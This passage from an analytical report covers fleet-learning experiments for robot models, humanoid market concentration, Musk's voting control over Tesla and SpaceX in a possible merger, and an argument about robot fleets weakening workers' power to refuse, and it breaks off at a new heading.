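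Many robots also do work that yields little useful data for factory and warehouse tasks. Greeting visitors at a park, for example, produces little data about packing boxes. According to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), service work in places such as shops, amusement parks and public transport drove the growth in humanoid shipments in the third quarter of 2026, while most projects in factories and warehouses were still experimental.

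Researchers have found scaling laws for robots, formulas that predict performance from the amount of data, the size of the model or the computing power. But *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that these laws mostly cover training before deployment, or extra computing during a single attempt. They don't describe a robot that keeps turning new experience into lasting skills. Only tests on working fleets can show whether this continued learning improves a model.

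### Tests on robot fleets

Wang, Li and colleagues (*Learning while Deploying*, 2026) tested the loop on 16 two-armed robots made by AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker by shipments and the employer of most of the team. The robots practised four grocery tasks, such as restocking a freezer, and four longer jobs, such as brewing tea. In four hours they produced about 60 robot-hours of data. People took over when an attempt needed correction. A central computer trained one shared model on the results and kept sending new versions to the robots. The shared model scored 0.95 on average, compared with 0.76 for a model that had only imitated human demonstrations.

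Less than half of this gain came from the fleet's new experience. Wang and colleagues first retrained the model on existing recordings, including failed attempts, and this alone raised the score to 0.88. Adding the fleet's data then raised it by another 0.07. For the four longer jobs, the score also included credit for each completed step, so 0.95 does not mean that the robots finished 95 per cent of their jobs.

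*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a larger test, with up to 96 AgiBot robots. People first trained the models with demonstrations and corrections. After that, they only marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the table. When a robot failed, software searched the whole fleet's successful attempts for moments similar to the last few seconds before the failure. The model then trained more often on what the successful robots had done. For example, a robot that jammed a charger while packing a phone box could learn from another that had placed the charger correctly.

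The researchers used all 96 robots for only one of the five tasks, packing a phone and its accessories, and at most 16 or 32 for the others. The success rate for phone packing rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent, and the average across all five tasks rose from 81.0 to 97.3 per cent. The researchers ran 120 trials per task on two robots that had contributed no data, so the improvement carried over to other robots of the same type. People controlling the robots remotely did worse on every task, by 16.7 percentage points on average.

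Larger fleets generally did better. With 16 robots, the phone-packing model failed in 16 of 120 trials, and with 96 robots it failed in two. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so the larger fleet also had about six times as much data. The test cannot separate the effect of more robots from the effect of more hours of data. With eight robots, the model became worse than it was at the start at both packing phones and assembling a stool.

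The training method mattered at least as much as the size of the fleet. With the search for similar moments, 16 robots improved from 79.2 to 86.7 per cent at phone packing. When the researchers turned the search off and trained evenly on all successes, the robots fell to 64.2 per cent. A company with many robots and a poor method could therefore fall behind a smaller competitor.

A fleet also needs staff and a good network. In one working day, the 96 robots completed 9,834 attempts. A typical phone-packing attempt took up 1.58 gigabytes, which adds up to about 15 terabytes for the day. The model ran in a data centre, which the robots reached over a dedicated connection. Something in the fleet broke down every 22 minutes on average, although the robots lost only 1.3 per cent of their time to breakdowns.

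Both tests support the part of the loop in which shared experience improves the model. They provide less evidence that the loop favours very large companies. Ninety-six robots are about 1 per cent of the humanoids that AgiBot shipped in the first half of 2026, so a medium-sized company could do the same for a few tasks. A fleet of thousands might learn hundreds of tasks that a small one could not, but neither test covered this. The tests also did not measure whether better robots attracted more customers.

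### Data without a fleet

A company can also collect movement data before it has any robots at work. Xiaomi recorded its 100,000 hours with hand-held grippers, which resemble a robot's hand and carry a camera. A person walks around a flat using the gripper to open drawers and pick up shoes, and the gripper records how it moves.

Xiaomi trained versions of its model on different amounts of these gripper recordings, then gave every version the same further training, mostly on data from real robots. It tested them on four household tasks, such as putting away shoes, in rooms the model had never seen. The model succeeded in 26 per cent of trials without any gripper recordings, 53 per cent with 2,500 hours of them, 69 per cent with 10,000 hours and 75 per cent with 20,000 hours.

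Each doubling of the data from 2,500 to 10,000 hours added about 8 percentage points, and the next doubling added 6. If this continues, a competitor with half as much data will be only a few points behind. That gap may still matter to a customer who needs very few failures. The grippers did not fully replace robots, because the further training in this test still used some of the more than 7,200 hours that Xiaomi had recorded with its own robots.

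Ordinary video of people at work might be cheaper still. *EgoScale* (2026) found that robots performed steadily better as researchers increased the first-person video of people used in training from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. According to *RoboJEPA* (2026), the start-up Dyna Robotics has trained a model on more than a million hours of human and robot video. If video can replace much of the robot data, large robot makers will lose some of their advantage, but companies with large video collections might gain one.

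Even with a lot of data, robot models are still poor at a broad range of tasks. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes LingBot-VLA, a model trained on about 20,000 hours of remotely controlled work by nine types of robot. The researchers then showed it 130 examples of each of 100 tasks on each of four types of robot, and tested it on those tasks. In a subset of 25 tasks, success kept rising as the data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. But across all 100 tasks, the best version completed only 16.9 per cent of trials, compared with 13.0 per cent for π0.5 and 7.3 per cent for Nvidia's GR00T N1.6.

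The gap between 17 per cent here and 98 per cent in phone packing suggests that models can become reliable at a task the fleet practises, but not yet at whatever a customer asks for. More varied data may not close this gap. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that a robot can cope with new objects and rooms but still lack physical precision, which depends on data from the manipulation itself. For example, a robot might recognise any plug in any kitchen but be unable to push it into the socket. *RoboJEPA* calls scaling laws in robotics "largely an open question" because good interaction data are scarce.

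### One model for many bodies

A model that works on many kinds of robot has more customers and can learn from all of those robots' data. But the same command has different effects on different bodies. If the command is to bend the elbow by 30 degrees, a longer arm will put the hand in the wrong place. Developers can avoid some of these errors by having the model output the position of the hand and each robot's controller calculate the joint angles.

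*VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model trained with data from a six-joint robot arm then controlled another company's seven-joint arm. Average success over six tasks fell only slightly, from 63.9 to 62.2 per cent.

Other researchers had much worse results in simulation. In *One Policy, Many Embodiments* (2026), success fell from about 89 per cent on the original robot to 35 per cent on a new one, though the rooms, objects and camera positions stayed the same. *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025) compared several ways of describing movements, and most failed completely on an unfamiliar industrial arm. After a few new demonstrations, the models that gave hand positions recovered, while the one that gave joint angles adapted worst.

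A small amount of new data can also help a model learn from other robots or from people. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports that an AgiBot robot's average progress on nine unfamiliar tasks rose from 38.3 to 55.4 per cent after researchers added 10 to 20 minutes of video from another type of robot. Video of people helped almost as much. These figures include partly completed tasks, and the size of the gain is uncertain because the higher figure has a standard error of 9.5 points. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) found that training on two types of robot gave a model a better start on a humanoid that was not in the training data, but it still needed further training on that humanoid.

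Similar limits appeared in older work on RT-X, a family of models trained on data from many robots. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), one of these models did better than the original methods in four of five areas with little data, but it did not beat a model made for one robot where data were plentiful.

How well a model trained on one robot works on another affects which kind of company will grow. If models transfer easily, one supplier can serve hundreds of robot makers, and a newcomer can sell a good robot body without collecting its own data. A few companies could then supply most of the models while many still make bodies. If transfer stays difficult, each maker needs data from its own machines, which favours large makers that also build models. In experiments so far, transfer often works but usually requires some new data.

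In LingBot-VLA's test on four types of robot, Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 completed 14.3 per cent of trials on one type but only 3 to 6 per cent on the others. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the large amount of data from that type in Nvidia's training set. A model supplier therefore has reason to seek data from many robot makers, and the makers have reason to provide it.

### Chips, simulators and factories

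Companies with competing robot models may still depend on the same chip supplier. Marciniak describes Nvidia as holding a strategic position in advanced AI processors and in the software developers use with them. A company that has adapted its code and staff to one supplier's products may find it expensive to switch, even if another chip is cheaper.

Control of a simulator could create a similar dependence. In a simulator, thousands of virtual robots can practise at once without breaking real objects. Nvidia offers both robot simulators and the chips to run them, so it could design them to work best together. But simulated practice cannot yet replace practice in the real world. LingBot-VLA completed between 87 and 89 per cent of trials on 50 simulated tasks, compared with 16.9 per cent on real robots. The tasks were different, so simulation may explain only part of this gap.

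A factory adds fixed costs for tools, testing and suppliers. AgiBot, which had built 20,000 robots by September 2026, told Global Times that setting up supply chains, quality control and maintenance was an entirely different challenge from building a prototype (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). A large maker can spread these costs over more robots and bargain for cheaper motors.

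So far, these costs have not kept competitors out. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, counts more than 140 humanoid makers in China. AgiBot's rival Unitree earned a net profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026. Counterpoint's figures suggest Unitree shipped roughly 11,000 humanoids in that time, so a maker does not seem to need hundreds of thousands of sales to be profitable. But Unitree also sells other robots, and many of the 140 companies may be losing money.

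### What helps newcomers

Newcomers don't have to pay the whole cost of development, because they can start from models that others have already paid for. Robbyant, the company behind LingBot-VLA, has released the model, its code and its test data, and Wu and colleagues could compare it with three other publicly available models. Xiaomi also promised to release its model, which it had built on Alibaba's Qwen. The 96-robot experiment started from π0, an earlier model by Physical Intelligence. Engineers on both sides of the Pacific are building on one another's work.

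The company with the best results also changes quickly. On RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, Xiaomi raised the best result from 46.6 to 57.4 per cent. *Beyond Data Scaling* lists 35 competing models on RoboDojo, another simulated test. Xiaomi reported the highest average success rate on RoboDojo at the time of publication, but this was only 13.9 per cent.

Open models are a limited defence against concentration. A company can keep its next version closed, and someone who downloads a model does not necessarily get the recordings used to train it. Small developers could therefore still depend on a few large companies that decide what to release.

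Cheap robots help newcomers collect their own data. AgiBot earned almost 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids, so it earned at most about 206,000 yuan ($31,000) per robot on average. At that price, 96 robots would cost about $3 million, although the ones in the experiment may have been more expensive. ITHome reports that low prices helped Booster Robotics, which sells mainly to developers and schools, enter Counterpoint's top five for the first time.

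Specialised suppliers let a robot maker buy parts it would otherwise have to develop, but a supplier may have ties to another robot maker. AgiLink, which has made more than 15,000 robot hands, is a spin-off of AgiBot, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026). AgiBot also develops joints and its own robot model. A small maker that buys AgiLink's hands would depend on a company connected to its largest competitor.

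Suppliers that sell one model to many robot makers reduce the need for vertical integration. Boston Dynamics, for example, does not have to train its own model if it can use Google's. But if a supplier succeeds, many robot makers may come to depend on its model instead of building their own, much as many phone makers depend on Android.

### Market shares by layer

The best recent figures are for humanoid robots. For the third quarter of 2026, Counterpoint gives AgiBot 28.8 per cent of shipments, Unitree 26.1, UBTECH 19.8, Booster Robotics 5.3 and Galbot 5.0. The squares of these shares add up to 1,956. The other makers hold 15 per cent between them, and none can be larger than Galbot, so they add at most 75 points. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of all makers' squared shares, is therefore between 1,956 and 2,031.

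Concentration was higher in the first half of the year. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports Counterpoint's estimate that AgiBot had over 43 per cent of shipments and Unitree 31 per cent. Another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted fewer robots but found almost the same shares, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). WAM's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026) gives Omdia's 2025 figures for the largest makers.

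| Period | Research firm | Humanoids shipped | Largest shares | Calculated HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Omdia | About 13,000 | AgiBot 39%, Unitree 32%, UBTECH 8% | 2,620–2,700 |
| First half of 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 | AgiBot 44%, Unitree 31% | At least 2,890 |
| First half of 2026 | Counterpoint | Over 22,000 | AgiBot 43%, Unitree 31% | About 2,900 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Counterpoint | Over 16,000 | AgiBot 29%, Unitree 26%, UBTECH 20% | 1,956–2,031 |

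A market with about three and a half equal firms would have an HHI of 2,900, and one with five would have an HHI of 2,000. The combined share of the top five hardly changed, from 86 to 85 per cent, because the shift in shares took place among those five firms. AgiBot shipped about 4,600 robots in the third quarter, slightly fewer than its quarterly average earlier in the year, while UBTECH's shipments rose to about 3,200. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, and a few large orders could reverse the shift.

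All these figures count units, so a small classroom robot counts as much as a full-size factory machine. In the first half of 2026, UBTECH had more revenue than Unitree (1.27 billion yuan compared with about 1.15 billion), although Unitree had shipped far more humanoids. Both revenue totals include other products, so they cannot replace the shares in the table.

Production of humanoid robots is much more concentrated by country than by company. Smart Analytics Global found that Chinese makers accounted for more than 97 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026. Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics, the best-known American makers, shipped only 150 to 500 robots each in 2025, according to Omdia. Chinese companies compete with one another, but they are all subject to the same government and could face the same export restrictions.

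The evidence for other layers is less exact. For chips and computing, Marciniak and Liu describe strong concentration but give no market shares from which to calculate an HHI. For models, a useful figure would be the share of working robots that use each one, but this is difficult to count because anyone can run an open model without telling its developer. Test results show several competing models and no dominant one, but they do not measure how widely each model is used.

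AgiLink's 15,000 hands are also weak evidence of concentration in components without a total for the whole market. Liu reports that factories in China installed 54 per cent of new industrial robots in 2024, but this figure does not show who made them. Among fleets, Amazon's million warehouse robots are the largest example so far, while AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 humanoids in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026. These robots do such different work that counting them as one market would not be meaningful.

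### How well the figures fit Liu's argument

Liu argued in April 2026 that embodied AI structurally tends towards concentration, because companies can reuse improvements across many sites and control can gather in layers that robot users depend on. But Liu warned that the need for capital, safety certification, maintenance and new ways of working could slow deployment.

The fleet experiments strengthen the part of Liu's argument about reuse, since robots did improve by learning from one another. But the market figures support the argument only partly. Although Liu expects control to gather in computing and models, the clearest measured concentration is in humanoid bodies, and it fell by almost a third between the first half of 2026 and the third quarter. Several companies have released competitive models, and none works well enough across many tasks to make the others irrelevant. Chips fit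 Liu's argument best, though that evidence comes from AI in general, not robotics.

A low HHI in one layer would not disprove Liu's argument either. All 140 Chinese humanoid makers could compete fiercely and still depend on one chip or model supplier. Marciniak similarly argues that customers may have a choice of many AI services that all run on the same infrastructure. To test this in robotics, researchers would need to know which chips and models the robots in use depend on, and how long their owners would take to switch to others.

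## How shareholder votes decide who controls Tesla's robots

Shareholders influence who controls a company's robots by electing the directors who appoint and dismiss its chief executive. Elon Musk is chief executive of both Tesla, which makes the Optimus humanoid, and SpaceX, which owns his AI company xAI. He has about a fifth of the votes at Tesla, where the board can dismiss him, but more than four-fifths at SpaceX, where nobody can dismiss him without his agreement. The two companies are negotiating a merger, and its terms will determine which of these arrangements applies to Optimus.

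### Control without most of the shares

SpaceX has two classes of voting shares. A Class A share carries one vote and a Class B share carries ten. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its stock-market listing, Musk holds 849 million Class A shares and, leaving out unused options, 5.22 billion Class B shares. After the listing there were about 7.57 billion Class A and 5.60 billion Class B shares. This includes 83 million extra Class A shares that the banks handling the sale had an option to buy, and which they took up in full, as SpaceX (2026) later announced. Musk's share of the votes is therefore:

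(0.849 + 10 × 5.219) / (7.571 + 10 × 5.603) = 53.04 / 63.60 = 83.4 per cent

SpaceX's documents give figures from 82.4 to 84.4 per cent. The highest figure includes the shares Musk would get if he exercised his 350 million options. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), which leaves the options out, gives 83.6 per cent. The lowest figure comes from a slightly different count of the shares in each class.

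Press reports, such as The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026), put Musk's stake in SpaceX at about 42 per cent. The share counts above give 46 per cent, or 6.07 billion of 13.17 billion shares, but they include 1.3 billion shares of pay that Musk has not yet earned. Without those shares, he owns 40 per cent. The same calculation using share counts from before the listing gives 42 per cent, which is probably the source of the press figure.

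Musk can already vote the 1.3 billion SpaceX shares that he was awarded as pay but has not yet earned, which carry about a fifth of all the company's votes. He keeps one billion of them only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values, up to $7.5 trillion, and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. Whether he keeps the rest depends on market value and on data centres outside Earth.

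This voting power is hard for anyone else to acquire. Most Class B shares become Class A shares when their holder sells them, and SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. Class B holders also elect 51 per cent of the directors, and only they can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Musk holds 93 per cent of Class B shares, and shareholders calculated in a letter of protest that he can be removed only if he votes for it (Fortune, 2026).

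Tesla has one class of shares, and each share carries one vote. Its directors serve three-year terms, and only three stood for election in December 2026, so even a large majority of shareholders could not have replaced most of the board at that meeting.

### From xAI to a possible merger with Tesla

Musk's companies began combining in March 2025, when xAI, the developer of the Grok AI models, bought the company that owns the social network X. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that SpaceX had considered merging with Tesla before it decided to buy xAI, according to International Business Times' *Tesla and SpaceX Weigh Historic Merger as Independent Committees Study Deal* (2026). SpaceX completed the xAI purchase on 2 February. It accounts for both purchases as deals between companies under common control, because Musk controlled the companies before and after.

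SpaceX then sold shares to the public, setting the price at $135 a share on 11 June and expecting trading to start the next day, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The 555.6 million shares in the main offering raised about $75 billion. The listing gave SpaceX shares a market price, which makes it easier to use them to buy another company. When SpaceX published its prospectus, Semafor reported speculation that SpaceX would soon buy Tesla.

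On 20 October, Musk told investors that SpaceX and Tesla had each formed a special committee of independent directors to study a merger. He said he couldn't join the committees' discussions because of a conflict of interest, and called the arrangement an "odd kabuki dance". The Financial Times identified the five members in November. Singh's *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger* lists Roelof Botha and Randy Glein for SpaceX, and Robyn Denholm, Kathleen Wilson-Thompson and Jack Hartung for Tesla. The committees were discussing an all-stock merger, in which one company pays for the other with its own shares.

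The committees may be less independent than their name suggests. Minval Politika's *SpaceX и Tesla*, a Russian-language summary of the Financial Times report, says that all five directors have long-standing ties to Musk, although the companies consider them financially disinterested. One person close to the talks thought it naive to believe anyone could plan and carry out the merger without Musk. Another said the two sides disagreed more than outsiders assumed.

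Tesla and SpaceX had not agreed to a deal when Tesla held its annual meeting on 3 December. Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board and leads its committee, told shareholders that she could not guarantee one, according to The Business Times' *Tesla chair steers clear of SpaceX deal at annual meeting*. There was still no agreement the next day, when Tiarsmith (2026) warned in *SpaceX Deal Is "The Only Way To Bail Out Tesla Shareholders"* that investors were treating the deal as more certain than it was.

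### Musk's argument about the "robot army"

In October 2025, shortly before Tesla's shareholders voted on a new pay plan for Musk, he argued that he needed "a strong influence" over the "robot army" Tesla would build. He also said shareholders should still be able to remove him. On an earnings call that July, he had said he wanted a larger share of Tesla, but not so large that the board couldn't fire him if he went "crazy", according to Westfield's *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026).

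Musk describes having enough votes to survive an ordinary dispute but too few to survive a serious loss of confidence. The concern behind this is reasonable. If Tesla had millions of robots and no large, stable shareholder, an investor could buy enough shares to take control of the company and its robots.

But each vote Musk gains makes it harder to elect directors willing to dismiss him. Suppose that holders of 70 per cent of Tesla's shares vote, including Musk, and that a director needs a majority of the votes cast. To defeat a director Musk supports, opponents need about 70 per cent of the other votes if he has 20 per cent of the shares, and about 78 per cent if he has 25 per cent. A founder can therefore become very hard to remove well before he has half the votes.

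Some of Tesla's investors think the board is already too close to Musk. In December 2026, the Californian public pension fund Calpers voted against re-electing Musk, Denholm and JB Straubel because it considered them not independent enough of him. The year before, investors had argued that Tesla's weak results and volatile share price showed it needed better oversight, in a case published by the Canadian responsible-investment group SHARE (2025). A New York public pension official, in a statement published by FinancialReports, urged shareholders to vote against every director then up for election.

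The same official wanted Tesla to repeal a rule that shareholders must own 3 per cent of the company before they can sue its directors on the company's behalf. At Tesla's October 2026 value of about $1.5 trillion, a 3 per cent stake is worth about $45 billion. Few investors could meet this threshold alone, so the directors have less reason to fear a lawsuit if they fail to supervise Musk.

The check that Musk described in 2025 would be much weaker if Tesla and SpaceX merged under SpaceX's rules. Tesla's board can dismiss him now, though it seems unlikely to. Under SpaceX's rules, the directors could not remove him even if they all concluded that he was misusing the robots.

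### Musk's votes in a merged company

The exchange ratio is the number of SpaceX shares that a Tesla shareholder would receive for each Tesla share. The committees have not announced one, so the calculation below uses two plausible values. The first, 2.6, follows from the approximate market values International Business Times gave in October, $2 trillion for SpaceX and $1.5 trillion for Tesla. The second, 3.5, would value the two companies equally.

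Tesla (2026) reported 3.752 billion shares in January. At 2.6 SpaceX shares for each Tesla share, its shareholders would receive 9.76 billion new SpaceX shares. Musk's portion depends on his stake in Tesla, which is the least certain number in the calculation. Glass Lewis (2025), a firm that advises investors on how to vote, put it at 15.3 per cent in October 2025. The Financial Times put his share of the votes at 20 per cent in November 2026, according to *Meet The Five Insiders Negotiating A $3.5 Trillion Tesla-SpaceX Mega-Merger Deal* (2026), an article on the partisan site Freedom Bunker. The calculation uses 20 per cent because it is more recent.

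If N is the number of new shares in billions, and all of them are Class A, Musk's share of the votes would be:

(53.04 + 0.2N) / (63.60 + N)

If every share had one vote, it would be:

(6.07 + 0.2N) / (13.17 + N)

SpaceX could also give Musk Class B shares for his Tesla stake and give other Tesla shareholders Class A shares. SpaceX's charter does not currently authorise enough Class B shares for this, but Musk has the votes to approve an amendment.

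| | 2.6 SpaceX shares per Tesla share | 3.5 SpaceX shares per Tesla share |
|---|---|---|
| New shares issued | 9.76 billion | 13.13 billion |
| Musk's votes if all shares have one vote | 35% | 33% |
| Musk's votes if all Tesla shareholders receive Class A | 75% | 73% |
| Musk's votes if he alone receives Class B | 80% | 79% |

The class of shares affects Musk's control far more than the exchange ratio does. With super-voting shares, he keeps at least 73 per cent of the votes at either ratio. His voting power would fall to half only if SpaceX gave about 19 of its shares for each Tesla share, valuing Tesla at more than five times as much as SpaceX. The Motley Fool's *A New SEC Filing Reveals Exactly How Many Shares of SpaceX* (2026) points out more generally that the ten-vote shares let SpaceX buy other companies without weakening Musk's control.

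This result holds when the uncertain inputs are changed. If Musk owns only 15.3 per cent of Tesla, the figures in the table's third row fall by less than one percentage point. Leaving out his unearned SpaceX shares has a larger effect, but he would still have 67 to 70 per cent of the votes.

Without super-voting rights, Musk would have about a third of the votes. He would still be very powerful, because someone with 35 per cent of the shares casts half the votes when 70 per cent of shares are voted. But other shareholders could outvote him if enough of them voted, and a board could dismiss him if the merged company also dropped the rule that only Class B holders can remove him.

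### The pay plan and its target of a million robots

In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan that could give Musk about 424 million shares in twelve equal parts between 2033 and 2035. Stocktwits reports that Tesla has already issued these shares to Musk's trust, but that someone else votes them by proxy until he earns them. SpaceX, by contrast, lets Musk vote his unearned shares himself. Earning the whole Tesla award would add about 11 percentage points to his share of Tesla's votes.

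To earn each part of his award, Musk needs Tesla to reach a set market value and a certain number of operating targets. The market values range from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion, according to the pay consultancy Meridian (2025). The operating targets include delivering a million robots, running a million robotaxis and reaching several levels of profit. Musk needs any three operating targets for the third part, any four for the fourth, and all twelve only for the last. He could therefore earn eleven parts without Tesla delivering the million robots.

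Omdia estimates that Tesla shipped at most about 500 humanoids in 2025, so the target of a million robots is at least 2,000 times that year's output. The award's supporters stress how hard it is to earn. On its campaign site, Tesla (2025) quotes John Foley of the Financial Times, who called the award "highly conditional" and noted that Musk receives all of it only if he also delivers a plan for his succession. That plan would also matter for the robots, because someone will eventually inherit control of them.

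A merger could remove some of these conditions. If another company takes over Tesla, some operating targets, including the million robots, could count as met under the pay plan's change-in-control clause even if Tesla had not reached them. Companies often include such clauses because a business absorbed into a larger one may no longer have separate results to measure. But here Musk has large stakes in both Tesla and its potential buyer, and he could receive shares for robots that nobody has built.

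How much Musk would gain depends on the price and on whether the deal counts as a change in control. If the market-value targets still applied, a price of $1.5 trillion for Tesla would meet none of them. A price of $2 trillion would meet the first, and one twelfth of the award would be worth less than $20 billion.

The clause alone gives Musk little reason to want SpaceX to overpay for Tesla. He owns a much larger share of SpaceX than of Tesla, so the more SpaceX pays for Tesla, the more his losses as a SpaceX shareholder exceed his gains as a Tesla shareholder. At October's market values, the higher exchange ratio would leave him more than $50 billion worse off than the lower one. But the clause could weaken the pay plan's incentive to build the robots.

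### The majority that Tesla needs

Tesla's shareholders are the main obstacle to the merger within the two companies. Musk has said that it needs the approval of 50 per cent of all Tesla shares, not just of the shares that are voted. Under this rule, not voting has the same effect as voting no.

Tesla has 3.752 billion shares, so the holders of just over 1.876 billion would have to vote for the merger. If Musk can vote 20 per cent, he provides 750 million, and the other 1.126 billion must come from other shareholders. If everyone votes, that is 37.5 per cent of the other shareholders' votes. If the holders of 30 per cent of all shares don't vote, the merger needs 60 per cent of the votes the other shareholders cast. With the same turnout, it would need only 30 per cent of those votes if the rule were an ordinary majority of votes cast.

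Small investors could therefore decide the outcome by not voting. They own around 20 per cent of Tesla, according to an estimate in Minval Politika's summary, and are enthusiastic about the company. Tesla (2026) has promoted a voluntary voting programme for them. The 424 million award shares, which Musk doesn't vote, also matter because they make up 11 per cent of the total. If the proxy holder didn't vote them, the merger would need correspondingly more support from other shareholders.

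Musk can approve the merger alone in the vote at SpaceX. Stock-exchange rules require a shareholder vote if SpaceX issues new shares equal to 20 per cent or more of those outstanding, and this merger would need at least 74 per cent at the ratios above. Musk said in November that he also had to represent SpaceX's other shareholders, and that he would "obviously get sued" if he forced a bad merger on them.

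SpaceX's rules make such a lawsuit harder to bring. Its bylaws require most shareholder disputes to go to a specialised Texas court, or to private arbitration if that court declines them. According to the prospectus, shareholders may also need a minimum stake to sue on the company's behalf. A lawsuit over the merger is still likely, but it would be a weaker check on Musk than his remark suggests.

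Both committees and both boards must approve the merger before the shareholders vote. Governments would also examine it because of Tesla's business in China and SpaceX's American defence contracts.

### The case for the merger

Tesla and SpaceX already depend on each other. Between January and April 2026, xAI bought $303 million of goods and services from Tesla, mostly large batteries, compared with $506 million in all of 2025. The two companies are developing Macrohard together, an AI system meant to operate computers as an office worker would. In March they announced Terafab, a project to make their own chips, and Intel later joined the project.

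A merged Tesla and SpaceX could decide on these projects without negotiating a contract for each. Terafab so far has only a general framework, and every specific project still needs a separate agreement between the two companies. SpaceX's audit committee must also review most dealings worth more than $120,000 in which SpaceX's directors or large shareholders have an interest. A merger would also remove the conflict that arises when Musk moves engineers, chips or data between his companies, since shareholders of one can complain that he is favouring the other.

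The merger could also help Tesla develop better robots. It would combine SpaceX's Grok models and data centres, which have about one gigawatt of computing power, with Tesla's factories, its Optimus robots and eventually fleets of them. The experiments with AgiBot's fleets suggest that this combination has value, although Boston Dynamics is seeking a similar benefit through a partnership with Google, without common ownership.

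Tesla's shareholders might also gain financially from the merger. They would exchange shares in a lower-margin carmaker for part of a faster-growing company, as SpaceX's revenue grew by 161 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Will Rhind of the asset-management firm GraniteShares saw the re-election of Tesla's directors in December as a sign that shareholders still supported the company's long-term plans for physical AI. But the election was not a vote on the merger, and GraniteShares has a commercial interest in shareholders' enthusiasm because it sells funds tied to both companies.

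### What shareholders object to

Most objections to the deal are about price. Some SpaceX investors fear paying too much for Tesla after a sharp rise in its shares. According to Tiarsmith, the investment-research firm New Constructs has called the deal the only way to bail out Tesla's shareholders, which implies that Tesla is worth less than its market price. Other critics warn that Tesla's shareholders would own a smaller part of a larger company that loses money. SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 and $4.3 billion in the first three months of 2026.

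The two groups cannot both be right about the exchange ratio, because a ratio too high for one is too low for the other. Both could still lose if the merged company is harder to manage or investors value it at less than the sum of its parts.

Shareholders also remember SolarCity, a solar-panel installer that Tesla bought for $2.6 billion in 2016. Musk was SolarCity's chairman and largest shareholder, and some Tesla investors sued because they believed Tesla was rescuing a company running out of cash. A Delaware court found the deal fair, and Tesla's other directors settled for $60 million without admitting fault. A person familiar with the current talks told the Financial Times that this experience made the directors "super careful".

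The committees could avoid some of these problems by recommending a smaller deal, such as a licence, joint venture or supply agreement. SpaceX and Tesla could then share chips and models while Tesla kept its own shareholders and board. The companies would still have to negotiate each contract, but Tesla's directors would keep the power to dismiss Musk.

If Tesla and SpaceX agree to merge, Tesla's shareholders will probably have to accept or reject the price and the voting rules together. An investor who likes the price would then have a financial reason to give up the power to remove Musk, even if they would have rejected that change in a separate vote. Tesla's committee could demand a single class of shares as a condition of the deal, and it has some bargaining power because Musk needs Tesla's shareholders to approve the merger. But SpaceX's Class B shareholders must approve any change to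 their rights, so SpaceX could not accept this condition without Musk's consent.

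## How owning many robots could turn into political power

Shareholder votes help decide who gives orders to a company's robots, and commanding a large enough fleet might also give someone power over people outside the company. Governments and employers have always needed many people to carry out their plans, and those people can refuse. Refusal would matter less if robots could do the same work and a few people controlled them. This reasoning is plausible, but today's robots are too few and too clumsy to replace most workers, and even a very large fleet would not automatically give its owner the means to use force.

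### The argument from replaceable cooperation

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Rulers and owners depend on many people who can refuse to work or fight.
2. Capable robots, together with AI that does office work, could replace many of these people.
3. A few people could command those robots.
4. Therefore an important check on rulers and owners could weaken.

Soldiers and workers have forced political change by refusing to cooperate with their governments. In 1917 soldiers in Petrograd refused to keep firing on crowds and joined them, and the tsar abdicated within days. In 1980 strikers at the Gdańsk shipyard made Poland's communist government accept an independent trade union. The government was better armed than the strikers, but it needed their work.

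*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader version of the argument, in which power is spread out today because economies, states and cultures need human labour, thought and consent. As AI replaces these, strikes, consumer choice and voting may lose some of their effect. The reason is less obvious for voting, but presumably a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes or military service has less reason to respect an election it has lost.

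The second premise is a forecast, and current robots provide little evidence for it. The best version of the robot model LingBot-VLA completed only 17 per cent of trials across 100 tasks. But robots could weaken a strike without replacing every worker. Suppose a power station employs 200 people and needs 20 of them to keep generating electricity. Robots that could do the work of those 20 would remove most of the strike's effect, even if they could do no other work there.

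The third premise fails if buyers get full control of their robots. A company that sells a million robots on those terms makes a lot of money, but it can no longer command or update the robots.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist on separate evidence for each step in an argument of this kind. They discuss a process in which people hand important decisions to AI, lose meaningful influence and finally lose any realistic way to regain it. The first step does not prove the later ones, because people may keep the right to overrule or replace the system. The same applies when a human owner gains the power. If someone gives each of the three premises above a 60 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all three hold is 0.6³, or about 22 per cent. Even then, they show only that one check could weaken, and courts, elections and rival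 companies might still work.

### Economic dependence

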